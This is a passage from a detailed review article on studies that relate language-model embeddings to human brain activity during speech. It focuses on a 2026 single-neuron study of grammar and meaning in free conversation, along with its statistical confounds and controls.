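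Speaking and listening involved mostly different channels. The team found 210 channels that matched the model during speaking and 286 during listening. Of the 420 channels in either group, 76 (18 per cent) were in both. If the two groups were unrelated, about 31 would overlap by chance, so some of the overlap is real. The true overlap is probably larger than 18 per cent, because a channel that narrowly misses the significance threshold in one condition counts as unshared. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto, 2025) used fMRI during hours of spontaneous conversation and also found that brain activity for speaking and listening was partly shared and partly distinct.

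Other groups studied when the content of a word appears in the brain. Zada and colleagues (2024), in *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, report that during face-to-face conversation, it appears in the speaker's brain before the word is spoken and in the listener's brain afterward. Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, found the same order in 100 hours of everyday conversation, using embeddings from Whisper, a speech-to-text model. These embeddings also predicted brain activity better than traditional symbolic descriptions of language did.

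### What else could produce the match

Cai called the extent of the match "quite surprising" in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists use brain implants and AI to map language processing*. But besides meaning and grammar, embeddings also reflect how common a word is and where it appears in the text, and words close together have similar embeddings. Any of these could produce a correlation with brain activity.

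Slow drift is the simplest example. Suppose a channel's signal rises slowly over an hour while the conversation moves from family to football. An encoding model fitted to a random half of the words will learn to associate football words with high activity. It will then predict activity well in the other half, even though the channel responds to neither topic.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues published the most influential comparison of language models and brains, testing 43 models on three sets of recordings. GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain activity better too. The team took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well. But the team had split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in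 both the fitting set and the test set, and the scores may partly reflect that overlap.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reanalyzed the same recordings, first in Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, and then more fully in Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They built a baseline that had no information about the words and encoded only which samples came from the same passage, sentence or story and how close together they were. With random train-test splits, this baseline roughly matched or outperformed GPT-2 XL at predicting brain activity in all three datasets.

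When the group instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline scored zero, as it must by design. GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero. In the passage-reading data, the ranking of its layers roughly reversed. Among models with contextual embeddings, how well a model predicted words was no longer significantly related to how well it predicted brain activity.

Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining score came from simple features. One was position, such as whether a sentence came first or last in its passage. Another was word rate, the number of words in each sample. For the passages they added static word embeddings. They measured the overlap like this:

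share accounted for = 1 − (*R*²(both) − *R*²(simple)) / *R*²(language model)

*R*² is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If a language model explains 5 per cent of the variance, the simple features explain 4 per cent and the two together explain 5.5 per cent, then the language model adds 1.5 points. The simple features account for 1 − 1.5/5, or 70 per cent, of its score. The actual results for GPT-2 XL were as follows:

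| Recordings | Share due to closeness in time (random splits) | Share due to simple features (whole blocks held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages read, fMRI, 10 people | over 80% | over 85% |
| Single sentences read, surface electrodes, 5 people | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories heard, fMRI, 5 people | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also accounted for over 98 per cent of an untrained GPT-2 XL's score, which undercuts the idea that these models' architecture is itself brain-like.

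The language model's match can still be meaningful despite a large overlap. Static embeddings carry word meaning, so the figure for the passages shows mainly that context added little. Word position can also be a proxy for something linguistic. In the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the meaning of the sentence builds up, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of position from that of accumulating meaning.

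The same question applies to Cai's conversation study. Shuffling the activity across words breaks its link with language, but it also breaks up any slow drift, so a correlation caused by drift would disappear too. Cai and colleagues did check for effects of sound, and found that channels that matched GPT-2 responded no more strongly to loudness or pitch than channels in general. They also repeated the analysis with BERT and found at least as many matching channels. Neither check controls for position or word rate.

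### Replies and newer tests

Samuel Nastase, who has worked on many such studies with Uri Hasson's group at Princeton, reviewed a preprint of the Los Angeles paper in *Open reviews* (Nastase, 2025). He calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain errors but warns readers against dismissing the whole field. Many groups already held out continuous stretches of data, and some had controlled for word rate since 2016. Nastase also argues that the paper's three datasets are small and unusual. The link between predicting words and predicting brain activity had appeared in much larger datasets, including a study with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording.

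Hadidi and colleagues largely accept this in the published paper. Of 28 studies that used other datasets, they found only one with random splits, and they limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analyzed. They also changed the title, which said in the preprint that illusions of alignment "emerge from" fragile methods and now says that spurious alignment "can emerge" from them.

After a reviewer asked for a baseline, Hong and colleagues added controls. Their contextual embeddings predicted brain activity better than an untrained model, static embeddings, or sets of features covering speech sounds, parts of speech and word frequency. This is good evidence that training and context matter, at least for people listening to a podcast. However, the added features did not include position or word rate. The embeddings were also compared with each baseline separately, which does not show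 how much a language model adds to all of them combined.

Azizpour and colleagues examined brain signals that come before a word, using recordings from people listening to about ten hours of stories and to a half-hour podcast. A word's embedding predicted brain activity up to a second before the word began, even after the team removed the influence of the eight previous words. Earlier researchers had interpreted such signals as a sign that listeners activate the next word in advance.

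To test this, the team fitted the encoding model to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the match was strongest, and applied it to earlier moments. If the brain had activated the word in advance, the same weights should have worked. They worked only in a window of at most 400 milliseconds just before the word, and even this effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the earlier activity that correlated with later activity. Azizpour and colleagues also cite Schönmann and colleagues (2025), who found a similar pattern without brain data, using embeddings to predict the sound of the speech.

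A listener's brain activity correlates with a word before the word begins, even though the listener is not planning it. The same correlation in a speaker is therefore not enough to show that the speaker is planning the word. Stronger evidence would require a comparison with listening or a control for the words already spoken.

Another approach is to find out which parts of an embedding do the predicting. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list in which most entries are zero and many have a recognisable meaning. One entry is high for descriptions of places, for example, and another for talk about emotions. They added a measure of how unexpected the words were, called surprisal:

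surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Eight people heard 200 sentences, three times each, in a powerful fMRI scanner. The sparse features predicted the responses about as well as the full embeddings. In the temporal lobe, they clearly improved predictions beyond surprisal alone. In the middle frontal gyrus, surprisal alone predicted responses about as well as any model, and this result held in two other datasets. Williams's group had recorded neurons in this region that were tuned to speech sounds and to categories of meaning. The findings need not conflict, because differences between single neurons can cancel out in a scan.

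One of the two features that the analysis selected most often tracks how many pieces the language model splits a sentence into. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this mostly reflects rare words, which the model breaks up. Most of the predictive power came from the broadest features, not the thousands of finer ones. Lepori and colleagues read this as a real correspondence between brains and language models, though they note that scans may be too coarse to detect fine distinctions.

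Two papers from May 2026 are more sceptical. One of them, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), found that language models predict brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French. But surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, did not reproduce the layer-to-layer changes in how well the models' predictions matched brain activity. This is evidence against word prediction as the main reason for the match. A stable link between word meanings and brain activity could be enough to explain it.

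*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a much stricter test, in which a language model had to beat several controls, including its own embeddings shifted in time against the recording. This shift is harder to beat than random shuffling because it preserves slow drift while breaking the link to particular words. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. This is weaker evidence against alignment than it seems, because only 35 of the 414 initial comparisons had a positive correlation with the brain. Hong and colleagues obtained clear positive scores from the kind of podcast recordings that Jia also used, so Jia's processing may have lost some of the signal.

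### Subjects and objects in spoken sentences

Grammar is hard to isolate by correlating brain activity with language model embeddings. Hadidi and colleagues built embeddings that kept a sentence's structure but averaged out its content. In the passage data, position and word rate accounted for over 80 per cent of the brain activity these embeddings explained. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what people say.

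In *Decoding words during sentence production*, Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) studied ten surgical patients who had electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere. The patients used only six nouns: "chicken", "dog", "Dracula", "Frankenstein", "ninja" and "nurse". They first named pictures of the characters one at a time, and later described cartoons of one character doing something to another. A question beforehand prompted either an active or a passive sentence. "Who poked whom?" led to "The chicken poked Dracula", and "Who was poked by whom?" led to "Dracula was poked by the chicken".

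The team trained decoders on the picture-naming data and tested them on the sentences. Each decoder learned the patterns of activity for the six nouns in one brain region, during one 50-millisecond window between 750 milliseconds before speech and 250 milliseconds after it began. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Because the training data contained only isolated words, a decoder that worked on sentences must have picked up something about the noun that stays the same in both settings.

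In active sentences, the decoders detected each noun around the time the patient said it. In passive sentences, they detected both nouns throughout. The sensorimotor cortex, which controls speech movements, still followed the spoken order. The difference came from two regions further forward: the inferior frontal gyrus, which mostly carried the subject of the passive sentence, and the middle frontal gyrus, which mostly carried the object (the team's term for the character after "by"). NYU Tandon's *Syntax on the brain* suggests that speakers may need extra working memory to hold both nouns in mind during a passive.

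Morgan and colleagues conclude that these regions encode a word's grammatical role. But in a passive sentence such as "Dracula was poked by the chicken", Dracula is the subject, the first noun and the character being acted on, so activity linked to the word could reflect any of these. The statistics also treat decoders as independent, although many came from the same patient and from neighbouring time windows. The work shows that the form of a sentence changes how the brain processes its nouns, but surface electrodes cannot reveal whether single neurons distinguish subjects from objects.

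## The 2026 study: recording conversations and labelling every word

Morgan and colleagues controlled what their patients said and recorded from the surface of the brain. In the study NIH announced in June 2026, Jing Cai's team let people choose their own words and recorded single neurons. To analyze this unscripted speech, the team needed three things for each word: its start time, its grammatical labels, and a count of the spikes that came before it.

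### Participants and recordings

The eight participants were three women and five men with an average age of 40, according to Dolan, and all were already due for surgical monitoring for severe epilepsy. The researchers asked them about topics such as their feelings, their health, their opinions and the locations of things, and they answered freely in English. Over 14 sessions, the team isolated 579 neurons while the participants spoke 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences. The arrays were in different parts of the brain in different patients, according to Sares's article for the newsletter BrainPost, *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain*.

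These details come from NIH's release, Mass General Brigham's summary and the articles by Dolan and Sares. None of the four names the type of array, the parser (the software that labels grammar) or the language model. They also leave out session length, the time window for counting spikes, the statistical threshold for calling a neuron tuned, and any correction for running many tests.

An average session yielded about 41 neurons, 750 words and 135 sentences, which averaged 5.5 words each. At two or three words a second, 750 words take only four to six minutes to say. These averages matter more than the totals because researchers can compare a neuron only with the words spoken while they were recording it. Khanna and colleagues had about 54 neurons and 853 words per participant in their 2024 study of scene descriptions. The new study has more people, more places in the brain and much more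 varied speech, but it does not have more data on each cell.

There were 14 sessions and eight participants, so some people must have taken part more than once. If an array stayed in place between two sessions, it could have recorded the same cell in both, so the total of 579 might include some cells twice.

The sources differ slightly on why the patients had the arrays. NIH says the arrays were for a separate purpose, epilepsy monitoring, whereas Sares writes that the patients agreed to a temporary array so that the researchers could record single neurons. Both could be partly right, because patients in the earlier sleep study from the same hospital needed ordinary electrodes for their treatment and also had a research array. The difference matters ethically because an array that serves only research adds some risk for the patient.

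Because the arrays were in different places in each participant, comparing two brain regions partly means comparing different people, who also said different things. These differences are hard to correct for with only eight participants.

The count of neurons also depends on how strictly the team sorted the spikes. In the same group's 2024 study of listening, Jamali and colleagues kept a candidate neuron only if at least 99 per cent of its spikes were a millisecond or more apart, because a real neuron cannot fire again sooner than that. Khanna and colleagues dropped neurons that fired less than once every ten seconds. In six minutes of talking, such a neuron would fire fewer than 40 times over about 750 words. Neither study selected neurons for responding to speech, so their percentages refer to all the usable cells near the electrodes. If Cai's team also included neurons whether or not they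 responded to speech, their percentages mean the same thing.

### Matching words to spikes

NIH does not explain how the researchers aligned the transcripts with the recordings, but several of them had worked on Khanna's study, which describes a standard method. That team fed the sound into the same equipment that recorded the neurons, so that both signals shared one clock. A program called a forced aligner then used the audio and the transcript to find when each word and speech sound began, and people checked all the results.

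Small timing errors matter because words follow one another quickly. In the sentences that Jamali and colleagues played to their patients, a new word began every 341 milliseconds on average. If an aligner places the start of a word 100 milliseconds too late, the period counted as "before" the word will include its beginning. Neurons active in that period might then be responding to the movement of the mouth or the sound of the voice.

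A half-second window, like the one Khanna and colleagues used, is also longer than the usual gap between words, so some spikes fall in the windows of two neighbouring words. Jamali and colleagues tested the effect of such overlap by repeating their analysis without neighbouring words. The average selectivity index was 0.41, close to the original 0.38, so overlap had little effect in that study. It could matter more in speech production if neurons are active well before the word they relate to.

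After alignment, the data from an average session would fill a table with about 750 rows, one for each word. Each row would hold the word, its start time, 41 spike counts (one per neuron), and information about the word's grammar and meaning.

### Free talk compared with scripted sentences

Most language studies use words or sentences designed to vary one feature. Sares points out that this removes the spontaneity of ordinary speech, so the brain activity may not reflect what people's brains do every day. Cai and colleagues similarly argued in their earlier study of conversation that scripted turn-taking often makes the content and timing unnatural, and that results from repeated trials may not apply to ordinary conversation.

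Free talk also requires speakers to decide what to say, find the words and arrange them, as when a patient answers a question about their health. Someone who repeats a sentence gets the words from the experimenter, while someone who describes a cartoon finds the words but is told what happened, and often which form of sentence to use. Researchers can use the same recording of free talk to study nouns, phrases and meaning, whereas Morgan and colleagues' six nouns allowed a much narrower set of questions.

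The main drawback of recording free conversation is that researchers have less control over features that vary together, such as a word's part of speech and its position. In a scripted experiment, they can separate these two with pairs such as "He thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked him", where the pronoun comes first in one sentence and last in the other. In free conversation, they have to rely on enough of these contrasts occurring by chance.

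Patients may also repeat words from the questions they are asked. A patient asked "How has your health been?" may answer "My health has been fine". Neural activity before the patient says "health" could then partly reflect the memory of hearing it. Khanna and colleagues used pictures to avoid this problem.

Free conversation also produces many examples of some categories and few of others, and it may produce little complex grammar. The sentences averaged 5.5 words, shorter than the eight-word sentences that Jamali and colleagues played, and probably included many replies such as "I think so". Sentences that short have few nested phrases, so most of the information about deep grammatical structure must come from the longer ones.

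### One sentence labelled in full

According to Dolan, the team used two kinds of parsing. *Constituency parsing* divides a sentence into nested phrases. *Dependency parsing* links individual words directly, such as an adjective to the noun it describes. *Dependency Parsing*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2021), explains that these links have a direction and always join two words, and that phrases play no direct role.

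Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, open with a joke by Groucho Marx that contains a useful example: "I shot an elephant in my pajamas". If the speaker was wearing the pajamas, the phrases nest like this:

((I) (shot (an elephant) (in (my pajamas))))

Each pair of brackets is one phrase, and the outermost pair is the whole sentence. The sentence contains the noun phrase "I" and a verb phrase with everything else. The verb phrase contains "an elephant" and "in my pajamas", and "in my pajamas" contains "my pajamas". A word's *constituency depth* is the number of phrases that enclose it, which here is the number of brackets still open when the word appears.

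| Word | Part of speech | Constituency depth | Dependency relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | 2 | subject of "shot" |
| shot | verb | 2 | root (depends on no other word) |
| an | determiner | 3 | determiner of "elephant" |
| elephant | noun | 3 | direct object of "shot" |
| in | preposition | 3 | marks the role of "pajamas" |
| my | possessive | 4 | possessor of "pajamas" |
| pajamas | noun | 4 | modifier of "shot" |

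Grammars differ in how they draw trees, so the absolute depths depend on the one a parser uses. Comparisons between words matter more.

The joke works because the sentence has a second structure, in which the elephant is wearing the pajamas:

((I) (shot ((an elephant) (in (my pajamas)))))

"An elephant in my pajamas" is now a single noun phrase, so five of the sentence's seven words are one level deeper. The only dependency relation that changes is that of "pajamas", which now modifies "elephant" instead of "shot". A parser that picks the wrong structure will therefore cause more errors in the depth labels than in the dependency labels.

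Both structures are grammatical, so a parser needs some way to choose. Jurafsky and Martin (2019) explain in *Constituency Parsing* that this kind of grammar does not specify how to compute a sentence's tree, so a parser needs a separate algorithm. Modern parsers usually learn which structures are likely from sentences that people have labelled by hand. Conversation is harder to parse than edited text because speakers restart sentences, leave them unfinished and say "um". Random labelling errors would tend to hide real tuning, but systematic errors could make neurons appear tuned when they are not, for instance if the parser often mislabelled the first word after a restart.

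Depth is also hard to separate from word position. In the table, depth never falls from one word to the next, and its correlation with position is 0.94. A neuron that fired faster as the sentence went on would therefore look tuned to depth. This concern is serious because Hadidi and colleagues found that position could explain much of the match between brains and language models. Sentences such as "The man in the red hat left" help separate the two, because the last word is the shallowest. Dolan describes several control tests but none for position.

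A parser also works on the finished sentence. In the reading where the elephant wears the pajamas, "an elephant" has a depth of 4 only because of the words that follow it. Someone who thought of the pajamas after saying "elephant" would not have planned that structure, but the label would still include it. If speakers plan only a few words ahead, some depth labels describe grammar that the speaker had not yet planned when saying the word.

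### Which steps used AI

Reports on the study use "AI" for several kinds of software. One kind, parsers, used the transcripts to produce grammatical labels like those in the table. Many parsers are neural networks, but a linguist can check their labels by hand.

Dolan reports that the team used large language models to represent how a word's meaning changes with the words before it. The models' output is an embedding, which nobody can check in the same way. As a control, the team also gave the models altered text, with sentences swapped at random or real words replaced by meaningless ones.

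The parsers and language models needed no brain data. The team used the neural recordings only in the last step, when it related the labels and embeddings to the firing of the neurons. NIH is referring to this step when it says that AI models predicted features of speech, and those models could be as simple as a weighted sum.

Evidence that a neuron fires more before nouns depends on the parser's labels being right, and it would hold even if language models had nothing in common with brains. Mass General Brigham's statement that human neurons and large language models process language in similar ways depends on the embeddings, so it is open to the objections that Hadidi and colleagues raised.

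### Testing one neuron

Suppose researchers want to know whether a neuron fires differently for nouns than for verbs. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and a real test would use many more words.

| Next word | Spikes in the half second before each word | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Noun (5 words) | 6, 4, 7, 5, 3 | 5 |
| Verb (5 words) | 2, 4, 1, 3, 0 | 2 |

On average, the neuron fired three more spikes before nouns than before verbs. But the counts vary a lot within each group, so the difference might be due to chance. A *shuffle test* measures how likely chance is to produce a difference that large. The researchers keep the ten counts and assign the labels "noun" and "verb" at random, five of each. If the neuron does not distinguish nouns from verbs, the real labels should separate high counts from low no better than random ones do.

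There are 252 ways to label five of the ten counts as nouns and the rest as verbs. In ten of them, the averages for nouns and verbs differ by at least three spikes, with nouns higher in five and verbs higher in the other five. The probability of getting a difference this large from random labelling is therefore 10/252, or about 4 per cent. This probability is the *p-value*. The neuron is considered tuned by the usual 5 per cent standard, but not at the 1 per cent threshold that Khanna and colleagues used.

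Hundreds of words can be labelled in too many ways to try them all, so researchers test a random sample of labellings. Jamali and colleagues shuffled the labels 10,000 times when comparing pairs like "sun" and "son". To test whether neurons were tuned to a category of meaning, they used a rank-sum test, which replaces firing rates with their rank order, so one unusually strong burst cannot determine the result on its own.

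The test is far more sensitive with a realistic number of words. Suppose a session contains 150 nouns and 150 verbs, and a neuron fires about one spike before each word, with a variance equal to the mean, as is typical of spike counts. A difference of about 0.23 spikes per word would then be enough to pass at the 5 per cent level, so the neuron could count as "tuned" to nouns while firing only about a quarter more before them than before verbs. For a category with only 15 examples, compared with the other 735 words in the session, the difference would have to be about half a spike. Tuning to uncommon kinds of word is therefore easier to miss, which is one drawback of letting people talk freely.

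As in Cai's earlier conversation study, shuffling does not rule out slow drift in the recording. Drift is a smaller problem for parts of speech than for topics, because nouns and verbs are mixed throughout a conversation. If a neuron gradually fires faster over ten minutes, its counts will rise about equally for both. Shuffling also does not control for position in the sentence, so a neuron that responds to position may pass the test for nouns if nouns tend to come late.

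### How many neurons would pass by luck

With a 5 per cent threshold, a neuron with no tuning has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. For each feature the team tested this way, about 29 of the 579 neurons would pass even if none were tuned to it (579 × 0.05 = 28.95). If the neurons were independent, the number would usually fall between 19 and 39.

Testing several categories separately makes the problem worse. With independent tests for seven parts of speech, the chance that an untuned neuron passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. If none of the 579 neurons were tuned, about 175 would still pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.7 per cent. The correction accounts for the seven tests on each neuron but not for the number of neurons tested, so about 29 false positives would still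 be expected.

Dolan reports that about 9 per cent of the neurons, or roughly 52, responded preferentially to particular parts of speech. Seven uncorrected tests would have produced far more than that by chance, so the team almost certainly used a correction, a stricter threshold or a single test for all the categories together. In that case, chance would be expected to produce at most 29 such neurons, or about six if the threshold was 1 per cent for each neuron.

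Researchers can also correct across all the neurons. Jamali and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among those that pass, but they applied it to the nine categories within each neuron. If researchers applied it across 579 neurons at the 5 per cent level and 100 neurons passed, they would expect about five of those at most to have passed by chance.

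These calculations are less certain because neurons recorded in the same session share the same words, so they are not independent. If one participant happened to use most nouns at the ends of sentences, every neuron in that session that responded to sentence endings could appear tuned to nouns. Several neurons could pass together for the same accidental reason, so the number of false results could be well outside the range of 19 to 39. A result found separately in most of the eight participants would be stronger evidence than one found in the same number of neurons from two or three.

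## The 2026 study: what the neurons carried

### Three kinds of grammatical tuning

Cai's team found neurons tuned to the part of speech, constituency depth and dependency relation of the speaker's next word. Dolan gives the shares as about 9, 16 and 10 per cent of the 579 neurons, respectively, and Sares gives the same figures for the first two. *大脑如何构建句子*, by the Chinese journalist 季 (2026), gives a more exact 9.2 per cent for part of speech, which corresponds to 53 neurons.

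Some of these neurons will have passed by chance, about 29 per test at a 5 per cent threshold or about six at 1 per cent.

| Property of the next word | Share of neurons | Number of neurons | Remaining if 29 passed by luck | Remaining if 6 passed by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 9.2% | 53 | 24 | 47 |
| Constituency depth | about 16% | about 93 | 64 | 87 |
| Dependency relation | about 10% | about 58 | 29 | 52 |

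All three counts are well above chance even at the looser threshold. But about half of the part-of-speech and dependency neurons could have passed that threshold by chance. The evidence that such neurons exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular neuron is one of them.

Every word has a depth, so a test for depth can use all 750 or so words in an average session. A test for adjectives has only the few dozen adjectives the person said, so it will miss more of the neurons tuned to them. The larger share for depth therefore does not mean that the brain devotes more neurons to depth than to parts of speech.

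The accounts also differ on how selective the cells were. Dolan writes that part-of-speech neurons fired more just before a certain type of word, such as a noun or a verb. *Нейроны речи*, a Russian report in Наука и жизнь, describes groups of neurons that become active *only* before one class of words. Such a neuron would score 1 on the selectivity index that Jamali and colleagues used in 2024, and their tuned neurons averaged about 0.3. Dolan's weaker wording is safer because none of the accounts gives a selectivity figure for the new study.

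Dependency neurons fired differently depending on whether the next word would be, for example, a subject or a direct object. This is hard to interpret in conversation. People who answer questions about their health and feelings start many sentences with "I", so their subjects are often pronouns and their objects are more often nouns. Suppose that 80 per cent of subjects and 20 per cent of objects are pronouns, and that a neuron fires two spikes before any pronoun and one before any other word. Its averages will be:

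before subjects: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 spikes

before objects: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 spikes

The neuron fires 50 per cent more before subjects, although grammatical role has no effect on it. If many dependency neurons were like this, they should also have passed the test for part of speech. Sares reports very little overlap between the groups tuned to different grammatical features, which counts against this explanation but is not decisive, because a neuron can narrowly pass one test and narrowly fail the other.

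The conversations in Cai's study were all in English, and a second language would give a cleaner test of whether a neuron responds to grammatical role or to meaning. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that the person who likes something is the subject in the English sentence "I like it" but an indirect object in the Spanish equivalent, "me encanta" (literally "it delights me"). In a bilingual patient, a neuron tuned to grammatical subjects should respond differently to "I" and "me", while a neuron tuned to the person who has the feeling should respond to both alike.

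### What else could look like grammar

Several simpler properties of words correlate with their grammar. The table shows how each could make a neuron appear tuned to grammar, and lists the controls described in the accounts. The team may have run others.

| Property | How it could pass for grammar | Control mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | "I", "the" and "of" are shorter than most nouns and verbs | None |
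| Word frequency | The same short words are also the most common | None |
| Position in the sentence | Subjects come early, and depth tends to increase as a sentence goes on | None aimed at position |
| Pitch | Speakers tend to stress nouns and verbs, and stress raises pitch | Little overlap with neurons that tracked pitch |
| Articulation | Many determiners and pronouns start with "th" ("the", "this", "they", "them") | None |

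Articulation is a serious candidate explanation because Williams's group had already found single neurons that encode it. In Khanna and colleagues' 2024 study, about a fifth of the neurons were tuned to a particular group of speech sounds. A neuron that fired before every "th" would fire before a large share of determiners, so a test could wrongly identify it as tuned to determiners.

Sares and Dolan appear to disagree about pitch. Sares writes that the grammar neurons overlapped very little with neurons that tracked whether the spoken word was high or low in pitch. Dolan writes that the analysis did not address tone of voice, pitch or emotional inflection. Both could be right if the team measured each word's pitch as a check but did not study how speakers use pitch to express emotion or attitude.

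Researchers can control for all five properties by adding them to the encoding model and checking whether the grammatical labels still improve its predictions. Khanna and colleagues did this with word length. For depth, position is the most important property to add, because the two rise together in many short sentences.

### Separate neurons for grammar and meaning

Most language-responsive neurons carried information about either grammar or meaning, according to Dolan, and only about 2 per cent of all the recorded neurons carried both. That is about 12 cells. Some overlap would occur by chance even if the two kinds of tuning were unrelated. To count as evidence that the brain keeps grammar and meaning apart, the overlap would have to be smaller than that chance level.

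When two kinds of tuning are independent, the expected overlap is the product of their shares:

expected overlap = share tuned to grammar × share tuned to meaning

The accounts don't give either total, so the shares below are hypothetical.

| Tuned to grammar | Tuned to meaning | Expected overlap | Neurons out of 579 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 9 |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 12 |
| 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 26 |
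| 35% | 20% | 7% | 41 |

In the first two rows, an overlap of 12 neurons is at least as large as chance would produce, so it would not be evidence of separation. In the last two rows, it is less than half the number expected by chance.

If the grammar neurons are those that passed at least one of the three tests, the reported results put their share between 16 per cent (if all the others were also depth neurons) and 35 per cent (if no neuron passed two tests). Sares reported very little overlap, which puts the share towards the top of that range. If it is 30 per cent, the observed overlap between grammar and meaning is below chance only if more than about 7 per cent of neurons were tuned to meaning. In Jamali and colleagues' study of listening, 14 to 19 per cent of neurons were tuned to a category of meaning. If 14 per cent were in this study too, chance would produce about 24 neurons tuned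 to both, twice as many as the team found. The separation is therefore probably real, but this conclusion relies on a figure from a different task and partly different brain areas.

Missed tuning is another reason to make this comparison. Suppose 100 neurons carry both grammar and meaning, but each test detects true tuning only 40 per cent of the time. Then 16 neurons would pass both tests, 48 would pass one and 36 would pass neither. Three quarters of the neurons that passed at least one test would wrongly look like specialists. The comparison would expose the error, because if tuning to grammar and meaning were independent and 40 of 579 neurons passed each test, only about three would be expected to pass both, far fewer than 16.

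Missed tuning therefore cannot easily explain an overlap *below* the figure expected under independence, but the method of analysis could, for instance if the team had assigned each neuron only to the feature that fitted it best.

In their review of language models and the brain, Nastase and colleagues predict the opposite pattern, with grammar and meaning encoded by "overlapping subpopulations of neurons in a mixed and graded fashion". They draw on brain scans in which the same areas respond to both, earlier single-neuron recordings with mixed tuning, and language models, whose individual units usually respond to a mixture of features. Scans cannot show whether single neurons respond to both, since an area that does could contain separate neurons for each. Other recordings from 2026 also conflict on this point.

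They make a general argument and do not assess Cai's results. There is little outside comment on those results. Dolan quotes only Cai, and the only person NIH quotes from outside the team is Tucci, who directs one of NIH's own institutes.

### What the neurons carried as a group

Dolan reports that the neurons together captured the combined grammar and meaning of what people said. Cai told Dolan that neurons "work together to represent grammar, meaning, and sentence structure in a flexible, combinatorial way". NIH adds that the team's models could distinguish similar words and phrases, but neither NIH nor Dolan gives an accuracy figure.

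Pooling helps because a decoder can add up many weak signals. Suppose a neuron fires an average of 1.25 spikes before a noun and 1 before a verb, with the usual random variation in spike counts. If nouns and verbs are equally common, a decoder that uses this neuron alone will be right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. If it combines 53 such neurons whose random variations are independent, it will be right about 80 per cent of the time.

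But the team never recorded all 579 neurons at once. An average session had about 41 neurons, of which about four would be tuned to part of speech. In the same example, four neurons give an accuracy of about 59 per cent. To go higher, researchers must combine neurons from different sessions. Because people said different things in free conversation, researchers can match words with the same label, such as a noun from one session with a noun from another, and treat the two sets of spikes as if they came from a single moment. The result shows how much information the whole sample contains, but not how well anyone could decode one person's speech from the cells recorded in that person. The accounts don't explain which approach the team took.

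NIH says that the neural activity predicted properties of speech "across any topic of discussion", but doesn't explain how Cai's team established this. If the team fitted its models on some topics and tested them on others, the result is important because it would rule out slow drift as the explanation. Jamali and colleagues did a test like this in 2024 with a story about Elvis Presley.

季 reports that more research is still needed on how the individual units combine. A decoder adds up their signals from outside the brain, but that doesn't show whether other neurons in the brain do something similar.

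### Five words of context

Dolan reports that the neurons changed their firing with sentence context and incorporated information from up to five preceding words. Researchers can measure this by giving a language model one preceding word, then two, then three, and so on, until its embedding stops getting better at predicting the firing.

Sentences in these conversations averaged 5.5 words, so the five-word limit may reflect how briefly people spoke rather than how much context the neurons can use. For most words, a five-word window would reach back into the previous sentence or into the question the patient was answering. It is unclear from the accounts whether the team included the interviewer's words.

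For comparison, Наука и жизнь describes a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found three types of neural response during reading, one following single words, another groups of about four words and the third groups of about six. Five words falls within that range, though reading and speaking are different tasks.

The Russian report also describes the new finding as showing that the neural activity accompanying the previous five words influences the activity before the next one. Dolan's description supports a narrower claim, that knowing the previous words helps to predict a neuron's firing. This doesn't show how the words' influence reaches the neuron.

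### One second before the word

The predictive activity peaked about one second before the word, according to Dolan. Mass General Brigham says the signals emerged "up to one second" before it. These claims differ, because a signal that first appears one second before the word should peak later.

In either case, the signal comes early. Williams says natural speech runs at about three words per second (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2024). At that rate, a speaker saying "I shot an elephant" is just starting "I" one second before the start of "elephant".

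The early timing makes it less likely that the signal came from preparing the word's sounds, which is one of the alternative explanations. The signal peaked a full second before the word, whereas Khanna and colleagues decoded speech sounds most accurately about 200 milliseconds before a word. The timing also fits the idea that speakers settle a word's meaning and grammar before its sounds, though this comparison is between two studies with different tasks and methods.

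But the early timing also makes it more likely that the neurons were reacting to the words spoken during that second. The embedding for "elephant" reflects those words too. Azizpour and colleagues found a similar early match in listeners, who cannot be planning the words they hear.

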